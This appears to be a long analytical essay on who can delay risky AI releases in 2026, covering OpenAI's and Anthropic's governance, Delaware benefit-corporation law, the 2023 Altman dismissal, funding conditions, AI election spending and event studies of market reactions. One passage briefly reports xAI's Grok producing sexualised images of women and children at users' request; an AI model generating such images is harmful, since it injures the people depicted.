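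Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doubts that the powers will matter much. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports his view that Altman selected the current board and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. The same people therefore mostly supervise themselves. The Foundation is also a large shareholder. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, a 20% to 25% stake is worth $250 billion to $310 billion, so a 4% fall would cost the Foundation at least $10 billion that it could have given away.

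Outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee uses its power. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential.

If OpenAI broke its promises, the two state attorneys general could take it to court. They don't own shares and their budgets don't depend on the share price, so they are better placed than any investor to enforce a safety rule. Government testers could send them a finding, at least if it wasn't classified. But both offices would need to learn of the problem and understand it within the few weeks before a launch. They also can't take Anthropic to court this way, because it was never a charity.

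Private citizens have had less success. Elon Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit commitments, and former employees filed a brief urging the court to take those commitments seriously. Gioino reports that a federal jury ruled against Musk in May 2026.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Under section 365 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

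The law doesn't say how much weight each interest should get. A board could choose almost any threshold between the shareholders' 4% and the 0.6% that comes from counting all the harm, and say that it had balanced the interests.

Courts would rarely overrule a director's decision about how to balance the interests. A director satisfies the duty to balance them if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest, so a founder with $20 billion of Anthropic stock can vote on a costly delay. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests has not acted in bad faith, which makes it much harder to obtain damages.

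These rules protect directors whether they delay a model or release it. Directors of ordinary companies have some of the same freedom, but they must be able to justify caution as good for shareholders in the long run, which a court will usually accept. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founders of Craigslist, a classified adverts website, openly rejected making more money as a goal while trying to protect the site's community culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck down one of the measures they had taken against eBay and held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company can't pursue a purpose that openly disregards shareholders' profits.

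Directors of a public benefit corporation could announce that a delay will cost shareholders $60 billion and is still the right thing to do. They could also turn down a high takeover bid from a less careful developer. An ordinary Delaware board that has decided to sell the company for cash generally has to take the best price.

A company can give up its public-benefit status. Musk's xAI started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped the status by May 2024. Since 2020, a Delaware company has needed only a normal charter amendment to do this, approved by the board and a majority of the votes, unless its charter requires more. Anthropic's founders have the votes, but they would also need the approval of the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its directors.

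### Who can sue

Under Section 367, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if they own, alone or together, "at least 2% of the corporation's outstanding shares". If the company is listed, they need the lesser of 2% or shares with "a market value of at least $2,000,000".

At OpenAI, which is still private, 2% is worth about $25 billion. The Foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank hold more than that, but most other shareholders would have to combine their holdings to reach it. At Anthropic, 2% would be worth roughly $30 billion, so the lower $2 million threshold applies. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on the second day of trading, at which $2 million buys about 22,500 shares. Anthropic's listing therefore made the duty much easier to enforce, at least for people who can afford the shares.

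Nobody else can enforce this law. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to a person merely because the company's conduct affects that person or because they have an interest in its public benefit. A town that feared an AI-assisted attack on its water supply could not sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and CAISI could do so only by buying $2 million of Anthropic shares. Anthropic's own trust probably couldn't sue either, because it holds a single share with no financial value.

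Only investors can sue, and most of them would lose money from a delay. The statute would still allow two hundred worried shareholders with $10,000 of shares each to sue together, or one wealthy employee to sue alone. They would normally need to have owned their shares before the decision they were challenging, so they would have to buy before the warning. They would then have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest or made an absurd decision. A board that had read the test report and discussed it would probably win.

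Section 366 requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. But the directors choose the standards for measuring this, so the report can leave out an official risk finding unless those standards cover such findings.

### How Anthropic's trust works

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who at Anthropic can say no when its mission and commercial interests conflict. Anthropic's main answer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic created a special share class for the trust when it closed a funding round in 2023, and let the trust elect more directors over time. According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

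The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Lichtenberg lists the four in office in October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good group for governing a company but not like an AI safety body.

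The trustees cannot stop a release themselves. Popular AI notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management, so they can only choose directors and give advice. Suppose testers warned that a new Claude model was dangerous and the board approved it anyway. The trustees would have to find out before the launch and try to persuade the directors to delay it. If that failed, they could replace some of the directors, but the new board would still have to meet and order a delay in time.

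凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing TechCrunch, explains that for one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can also refuse to approve the trust's choice of director, or its removal of that director without cause. Anthropic's staff then decide by a vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, is on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story.

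The founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If they resist, the trust can be sure of only three of the seven directors. A dispute over a dangerous model could therefore end in a staff vote. Staff understand the danger better than other shareholders do, but they may also have most of their savings in the company.

In October the trust lacked a board majority because one of its four board seats was empty, leaving three directors it had elected and three others. The chief executive could break a tie under the charter then in force (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trustees could gain a majority by filling the empty seat.

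### Can investors abolish the trust?

Much of the commentary on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust says that stockholders can override it. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use the term "kill switch" for the power of a supermajority of stockholders to end the trust and remove the directors it chose. They wrote in May, months before the public prospectus, and acknowledged that the full details were secret.

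The charter from just before the listing contained no such kill switch. loops found that converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. Delaware law would also give the trust a separate vote on any charter amendment that weakened its share. If investors did have a kill switch, it was probably in the agreement that set up the trust, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

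It is unclear whether the switch survived the listing. The trust's share in the listed company has no expiry date, but KSL reports that the prospectus leaves open the possibility that the share could disappear or pass to someone else, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even then, the directors would have to follow the rules about Anthropic's public benefit purpose.

Even if the switch survived, outside investors probably couldn't use it alone. If it required 75% of the general vote, the founders, who have about 57% if they vote together, could block it, but would need about two-fifths of the other votes to pass it themselves. If only the publicly traded class counted, the founders would have about 15% of the vote, and outsiders could reach 75% without them only if 88% of outside shares voted for abolition. That is very unlikely because many small shareholders don't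 vote.

The claim that Wall Street can veto Anthropic's safety mission looks out of date. The founders are now a more plausible threat to the trust, though they could also protect it, depending on what they want. If most of them left and their special share disappeared, ordinary shareholders would hold any remaining power to switch off the trust. But Anthropic's board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so replacing the directors whom shareholders elect would take longer.

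### The argument that guardians backfire

Fried and Reiter worry mainly that guardians of a mission may do too much. Their chief example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to an independent board that chose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold Unilever securities in protest, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. A year later, Unilever enabled the licensee to sell the ice cream there permanently, the opposite of what the board wanted.

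Their other example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days. They conclude that guardians can harm both investors and their own cause, and that a kill switch reduces this risk by making guardians more timid.

Two cases are a small sample, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Unilever's loss is also hard to attribute to ice cream, because investors disliked its failed bid for a large consumer health business in the same period. More importantly, both sets of guardians tried something drastic and hard to reverse. Delaying one model three weeks for a government test is a much smaller step, and investors could recover from it.

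Fried and Reiter make another argument that is harder to answer. If only one or two developers have guardians, the others can take whatever business those developers give up, because guardians can't remove the pressure that a rival's investors put on it.

### Do the rules make investors want a delay?

The text of the rules best supports the claim that a board may delay a release against investors' wishes. Delaware's statute protects a director who puts public safety ahead of profit, and OpenAI's directors must do so on safety questions. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's designers, similarly says the corporate form "allows" a board to pursue profit and the mission together. But this discretion also lets a board go ahead with a release.

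The claim that the rules make investors want a delay is weaker. In every outcome, a share in a public benefit corporation pays the same as a share in an ordinary company, so it gives investors no new financial reason to wait. Of these rules, only the profit cap directly changed investors' payouts, and only for investors whose returns were close to the cap.

The rules might attract investors who would accept lower returns for a social purpose, though. In *Impact Investing*, Brad Barber, Adair Morse and Ayako Yasuda (2021) estimated that investors in venture funds with a social purpose accepted annual returns 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points lower than they could have expected elsewhere. If such investors owned most of OpenAI or Anthropic, they might well ask for a delay. Some early backers were probably investors of this kind, but OpenAI's later investors insisted on removing the profit cap.

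It is harder to tell why investors bought Anthropic's shares. Zinner estimates that the company kept about $117 billion from its listing and a private share sale, and everyone who bought those shares could read about the trust in the prospectus. Perhaps they approved of the mission, but even investors who disliked it had little reason to stay away from a company growing this fast, because expecting one delay like the one in the example should have lowered the price they paid by only 3%.

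OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public under this structure. Fried told Gioino that if the 2025 agreement keeps the company from listing at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify the terms.

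## Pressure without votes: funding terms, staff shares and OpenAI's board in 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's investors could not elect or remove directors. The venture firms had bought a share of its future profits, which gave them little leverage and no control, Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and was aiming for a $92 billion return, according to planning documents described in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). It had no board seat, and its right to approve major decisions, such as mergers, evidently did not cover the choice of chief executive. Yet when the board dismissed Sam Altman, he returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

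Much of the detail comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. Musk's lawyers picked many of the exhibits to support his case, so the record is partial.

### Five days in November

The board announced Altman's dismissal at noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents, Mira Murati, the technology chief and the board's choice for interim chief executive, told Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat and resigned within hours, and several researchers then resigned too.

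OpenAI's staff were about to sell some of their shares. Thrive Capital, OpenAI's largest investor after Microsoft, was leading the purchase, which valued the company at $86 billion and was due to close within weeks (Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023)). Thrive had not yet sent the money, and it told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect what it did next, NDTV reported. It was already talking to Microsoft about reinstating him, and Tiger Global, another investor, reportedly joined the campaign. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who came with him.

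On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. Microsoft had estimated that taking on the OpenAI team would cost roughly $25 billion, including the shares staff would give up by leaving. That is about $32 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees.

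More than 700 of those employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. Some venture investors were considering a lawsuit. Microsoft was also willing to see Altman return to OpenAI if the board resigned and the company changed its governance to prevent a repeat, according to BNN Bloomberg.

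On Tuesday Altman texted Microsoft's executives about possible new directors. They turned down Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Nadella objected to Bing Gordon, who had sat on Amazon's board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors (GeekWire). Late that night, by then 22 November on the East Coast, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. The share sale went ahead at the same $86 billion valuation (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*).

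### Why the board dismissed him

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 did not follow an official risk finding. Britain and the United States had announced their testing institutes only at the start of that month, and neither institute had published a result on any model.

Sutskever wrote a report for the other directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment not conducive to developing safe AI. The board relied on it in part when it voted 4–0, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site that covered the trial. Directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman responded that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

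Toner gave more reasons on a podcast in 2024. She said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes and had not disclosed that he owned its startup fund. Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that Altman had claimed OpenAI's lawyers had exempted the GPT-4 Turbo model from review by the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft. The company's top lawyer did not know where he had got that idea. Murati complained in testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

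The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This is compatible with most of what the directors who voted for it say. They claim that they could not oversee safety, or anything else, under a chief executive whose word they did not trust, but they do not claim to have found a dangerous model.

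The investors heard almost none of this. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement, and Courthouse News reports that he had tried to get one from board members. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces an email from that Sunday morning in which Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, told colleagues that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with his boss. So the board never gave the investors a safety argument that they could accept or reject.

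### What the pressure did

Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. The threat came mostly from the staff, but two investors had strengthened it without needing a vote. Microsoft's offer let employees leave without losing the value of their shares, and the money Thrive had not yet sent gave them a reason to want Altman back. In Hirschman's terms, Microsoft strengthened the staff's voice by making exit easier.

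The pressure was for continuity, not caution. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's suggested directors had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure that the company "doesn't blow up". He also wanted to stop its researchers from going to Google or starting a rival.

The same investors would probably resist a delayed release less strongly. Beltran (2023), in *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back*, reported fears that the company might become worthless. In the worked example, a three-month delay cost shareholders 4% of the company's value, so investors who expected to lose everything had about 25 times as much at stake. Employees also keep their jobs, their shares and their boss during a delay. If the directors had kept Altman and postponed a model for three months, with a written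 explanation, perhaps nobody would have threatened to resign.

The episode is better evidence about boards. OpenAI's directors had complete legal control and still lost the dispute in less than a week, because both staff and investors opposed them. OpenAI's present safety committee can stop a release, but it would face the same problem if most employees opposed its decision. Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They had recently lost their board seats, so they are hardly neutral, but they had joined the board hoping that self-governance could work.

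### Money that arrives on conditions

An investor with no votes can still attach conditions to its next payment. In 2022, according to Murati's deposition, Altman told staff that OpenAI needed to reach $100 million of revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales team. Delaying a product that year would have put both the revenue and the investment at risk.

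In spring 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, which would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. GeekWire describes the financing as contingent on the restructuring, but under SoftBank's published terms only half of the total depended on it.

This condition had nothing to do with the release of any model. It made it costly to spend longer negotiating how the company should be governed. Suppose that in September a state attorney general had asked for three more months, and that this raised the chance of missing the deadline from 10% to 60%. OpenAI's expected funding would have fallen by $10 billion. (Its shareholders would have lost less than that, because OpenAI would have kept the shares it was going to sell.)

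A deadline also helps anyone who can withhold consent. Microsoft had to approve the restructuring, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of computing from it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained their safety promises from OpenAI under the same deadline. SoftBank's condition may therefore have made OpenAI's safety rules somewhat stronger, though SoftBank presumably didn't intend this.

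**Amazon, 2026.** Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion by 31 March 2026 and another $35 billion later. GeekWire worked through the contract that Amazon filed with the SEC. Amazon may buy the remaining shares whenever it likes, but two events oblige it to:

- OpenAI files to go public. Amazon then has until four weeks after OpenAI notifies it, or five business days after the public filing, whichever is later.
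- OpenAI reaches a milestone, after which Amazon has five business days. The companies redacted the definition.

Before the deal was signed, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that the milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The published contract neither confirms nor rules this out. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals that stop when it reaches AGI, but that statement does not cover a payment that starts at AGI.

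If the milestone is technical, slower research would delay Amazon's $35 billion payment. For most of the contract's term, this would cost OpenAI relatively little. At a 12% annual return, receiving the money three months late costs about $1 billion. But Amazon's obligation expires on 31 December 2028, so if a safety warning that autumn led OpenAI to delay research by three months, it could lose the whole $35 billion.

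The listing condition has so far not forced OpenAI to list, although the payment that depends on it is very large. When Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, he also put off the date on which a listing would oblige Amazon to pay. OpenAI then spent the autumn seeking $30 billion from other investors, which is less than Amazon's second payment. Price may be part of the reason. The contract appears to fix Amazon's price per share at a level set when investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion, so at a valuation of $1.25 trillion the existing shareholders would be selling cheaply.

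Investors could use the same kind of conditional instalment to reward caution. Suppose a $10 billion instalment fell due only after government testers had cleared the developer's next model. The developer would get the money sooner by cooperating with the testers, and releasing the model before they cleared it would leave the developer short of cash. SoftBank and Nvidia reportedly planned to pay $30 billion each in three instalments, so the payment schedule for such a condition already exists. No funding contract for a frontier developer is known to contain such a condition. The Amazon contract may have a similar one, since the companies also redacted the events that would end Amazon's obligation, and these could include a serious safety incident.

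### Staff as shareholders

The $86 billion valuation in November 2023 was almost three times the $29 billion valuation when investors bought OpenAI shares that April. An employee whose stake was worth $1 million in the spring could expect about $3 million for it in the autumn, provided the sale went through. Many of those who signed the letter no doubt also liked Altman, or were afraid of being the last to leave. Both money and loyalty gave them reason to sign, so we can't tell from the letter which mattered more.

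Share sales reward growth because the outside buyers who set the price mostly care about revenue. Once a company is listed, the market rewards growth in the same way every trading day. An Anthropic employee with 100,000 shares who sold the permitted 10% on the first day of trading would have 90,000 left, worth about $8.7 million at $97 a share. A delay that took 4% off the company's value would cost this employee roughly $350,000.

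Some staff also think the danger is extreme. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at more than 10%, as Randall reported. He thought the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. In extinction, the employee in the example would lose their life, valued at the $13 million used earlier, and their $8.7 million of shares, a total of $21.7 million. If they care about nobody else, they should accept the $350,000 loss from the delay only if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1.6 percentage points ($350,000 divided by $21.7 million). Three more months of work on one model would then have to remove about a sixth of a 10% risk, which is a lot to expect.

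But most people care about somebody else, which brings the threshold close to zero. So shares alone probably don't explain why worried researchers stay. Many seem to believe that the work will happen anyway and that it is better for careful people to do it.

Others leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation the same week and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Nobody has reported that his resignation or Hubinger's post delayed a model. People who leave also usually keep the shares they have already earned, so their financial interest in the company's growth may not change.

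OpenAI once used those shares to keep former employees quiet. Until May 2024, departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they did not sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost his family about 85% of its wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements in *Vox*, OpenAI dropped the threat and released former staff from their promises.

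Staff pressure can also favour restraint. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. The contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue, so losing it barely affected the value of employees' shares. Delaying a frontier model could reduce that value far more, so it would be a much harder test of whether staff will press for restraint.

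### Spending on elections

Investors can also try to influence whether the government gets the power to stop a release. In the November 2026 elections they did this mostly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Two opposing networks spent most of it.

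| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wants | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest named individual donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Dario Amodei and Peter Lofgren of Anthropic, about $1 million each |
| Spent for or against candidates | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |

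Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts $80.8 million in disclosed contributions to their network. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that the network had claimed more than $125 million by February, and lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway among its donors. An affiliated nonprofit does not have to disclose its funding, which may explain some of the difference.

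The Public First total combines the figures for two committees, one for each party, from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Several donors work at Anthropic. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that safety had taken second place to products, gave $600,000 across the network, including $400,000 recorded in Transformer's *Public First* (2026). Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta gave smaller amounts.

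Most of the network's money came through a nonprofit, Public First Action, which says it has raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). It does not have to name its donors. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had given $40 million on condition that none of it be used to elect candidates. Such a restriction only partly limits campaign spending, because a group that pays for public education with one donor's money can spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

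The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores had co-written the state's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the effect of the spending is unclear.

Both networks then became more careful. Sledge (2026) calculated in late October, in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In those races, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, who lost. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the AI and cryptocurrency industries' money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Altman had already said in October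 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

It could still make financial sense for shareholders. A law that made every developer wait three months would cost the owners of a $1.5 trillion company up to $42 billion, by the earlier figures. At that upper figure, Leading the Future's $37.3 million would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such a law by 0.09 percentage points.

Public First's donors fit this calculation less easily, because many of them also own shares in a developer and want rules that would cost it money. Anthropic says governments should be able to "slow or block" the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Critics cited in Citation Needed's *Public First* suspect that Anthropic favours policies that would help its business. Both could be true, since such a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

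## What investors did after warnings, delays and a forced withdrawal

When a warning worries investors, shareholders can sell and buyers can offer less. Either reaction should lower the share price, even if no investor contacts the company. Economists look for such reactions with event studies, which estimate how much of a price change came from a particular piece of news.

### How an event study works

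Share prices change every day for reasons that have nothing to do with the company. An event study subtracts the part of the change that the whole market explains:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return on the day of the news, and M is the market's return that day. β is how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, which is usually close to zero. Researchers estimate α and β from earlier trading, typically over about a year.

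Suppose a developer's shares fall 5% on the day of a bad test result, while the market falls 1%. If β is 1.5 and α is zero, the shares would normally have fallen 1.5%, so the abnormal return is −3.5%. For a company worth $1,500 billion, that is an abnormal loss of $52.5 billion.

Even this fall of 3.5% might be chance. If abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 2%, the fall is 1.75 standard deviations, and researchers usually require at least 1.96 to call a result statistically significant.

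Smaller reactions are much harder to detect. In the earlier example of a confidential test result, the expected loss was 0.7% of the company's value. Averaging over several findings reduces the noise only by the square root of their number, so a researcher would need about 32 such findings to have an even chance of detecting a loss of that size. A flat share price after one warning is therefore weak evidence that investors ignored it.

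The method also assumes that only one important thing happened that day. If a developer announces a safety problem and weak sales on the same morning, the formula gives a single abnormal return, with no way to divide the fall between the two. Researchers often drop such days, but for AI developers in 2026 this would leave very few days to study.

| Date | News | Kind of news | What investors did |
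| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Inquiries into Grok's sexualised images | Official inquiries, without a test result | Put $20 billion into xAI |
| June 2026 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Government order | Sold a small derivative, but kept their shares |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei's call to slow down | Developer's own warning | Sold chipmakers, bought cybersecurity and software companies |
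| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Developer's own tests | Put in more money that autumn |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's listing, after a long list of risks | Developer's own warning | Bought more shares than planned, above the expected price |

None of these events is a clean test of how investors respond to an official risk finding. The June order comes closest, but it was also a ban, so investors may have been responding to the ban rather than the finding.

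### Funding for xAI during the Grok inquiries

In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok produced sexualised images of women and, in some cases, children. By 5 January 2026, India's government had ordered X to make changes, the British regulator Ofcom had contacted the company, and the European Commission was looking into the matter.

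On 6 January, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target, at a reported valuation of about $230 billion. The investors included Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority, MGX and Nvidia. Ofcom, California's attorney general and the Commission opened formal investigations later that month. None of the named investors is known to have publicly asked xAI to restrict Grok.

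The timing probably makes these investors look more indifferent than they were. News reports had described a round at this valuation in November, so most of the investors had presumably agreed to invest before the images spread. But the inquiries gave them little financial reason to pull out. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. On revenue of, say, $3 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, about 0.13% of xAI's valuation.

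In February, SpaceX agreed to buy xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. That price is weak evidence of what outside investors thought, because Musk controlled both companies.

### Anthropic's price around the June order

Anthropic had no listed shares when the Commerce Department forced it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, so traders used substitutes. Yellow's *Anthropic Pre-IPO Bets Slide After US Ban Hits Claude Fable 5* reported that an Anthropic "perpetual contract", a bet on the company's value with no expiry date and no share ownership, fell 3.7% on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. Only about $8.6 million of these contracts were outstanding, so a few traders could have moved the price.

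By contrast, the price of real shares rose in the private market. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*, reported that secondary sales, in which existing holders sell to new investors, implied a valuation of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic by 10 July. They had implied $1 trillion about three months earlier, and the company's May funding round had valued it at $965 billion.

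This increase is also poor evidence because brokers described almost no sellers, so a few eager buyers could set the price, much as in Miller's model of markets without short selling. Anthropic had also announced in May that transfers without board approval were void, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026), so some buyers may not own anything. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) gives a more conservative estimate, which works out at about $59 a share.

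A researcher probably could not have used Amazon's listed shares instead. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was then worth at most about $160 billion, so a 4% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon at most about $6.4 billion. Amazon was worth more than $2 trillion, so that loss would have been about 0.3% of its value, too small to distinguish from ordinary daily changes in its share price.

The lack of sellers suggests that few shareholders were desperate to get out. But they had other reasons to wait, since a listing was coming and the ban might soon end. David Linthicum, the cloud analyst, told Roytburg that he expected Anthropic and the administration to make up within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. He also thought OpenAI might hesitate before its next release, for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. That caution would be a commercial response to the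 government's power to stop sales.

### The Monday after Amodei's essay

Amodei published his call to slow down on Saturday 12 September, and markets reacted on Monday. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) gives prices from that morning. The closing figures come from *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026), the German financial magazine BÖRSE ONLINE, and *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026).

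| | Monday morning | Close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Down more than 3% | Down 3.4% |
| AMD (chips) | Down 5–6% | Down 4% |
| Marvell (chips) | Down 5–6% | Down 7–10% |
| Alphabet | Up almost 2% | See below |
| Microsoft | Up 1.6% | See below |
| Meta | Up 1.4% | See below |
| Amazon | Down 1.6% | See below |
| Nasdaq composite index | Down as much as 1.3% | Down 0.6% |
| Brent crude oil, per barrel | Above $108 | $105.68, up 1% |
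| Yield on 10-year US government bonds | Touched 5% | 4.98%, against 4.96% on Friday |

The reports of the market close do not give figures for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. But Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that the communication services sector closed up 2.79%. Alphabet and Meta make up most of that sector, so their gains probably lasted until the close. Microsoft belongs to the technology sector, which fell 1.67%, and its closing price is harder to guess.

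Nvidia's fall is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. The S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, fell 0.5% the same day. If Nvidia's β is 1.8, its shares would normally have fallen 0.9%, so the abnormal return was −2.5%. That is well within the range of chance if the standard deviation is 2%, as in the earlier example.

Shares in cybersecurity companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks gained 12% to 14%. Several software stocks that had fallen on fears of competition from AI also recovered, including Adobe, up 5.3%, and the tax software maker Intuit, up 5.5%. Investors who expected an imminent catastrophe would have had little reason to buy tax software stocks. These trades make more sense if investors expected AI to develop more slowly and businesses to spend more on cybersecurity.

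Other news could explain part of this. Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that Wednesday, and higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits, which matter a great deal to AI companies. Fighting in the Middle East had pushed up oil prices. But by the close, oil and bond yields had lost much of their morning gains, while Marvell had fallen further. Rates and oil also do not explain well why chipmakers fell while their largest customers rose.

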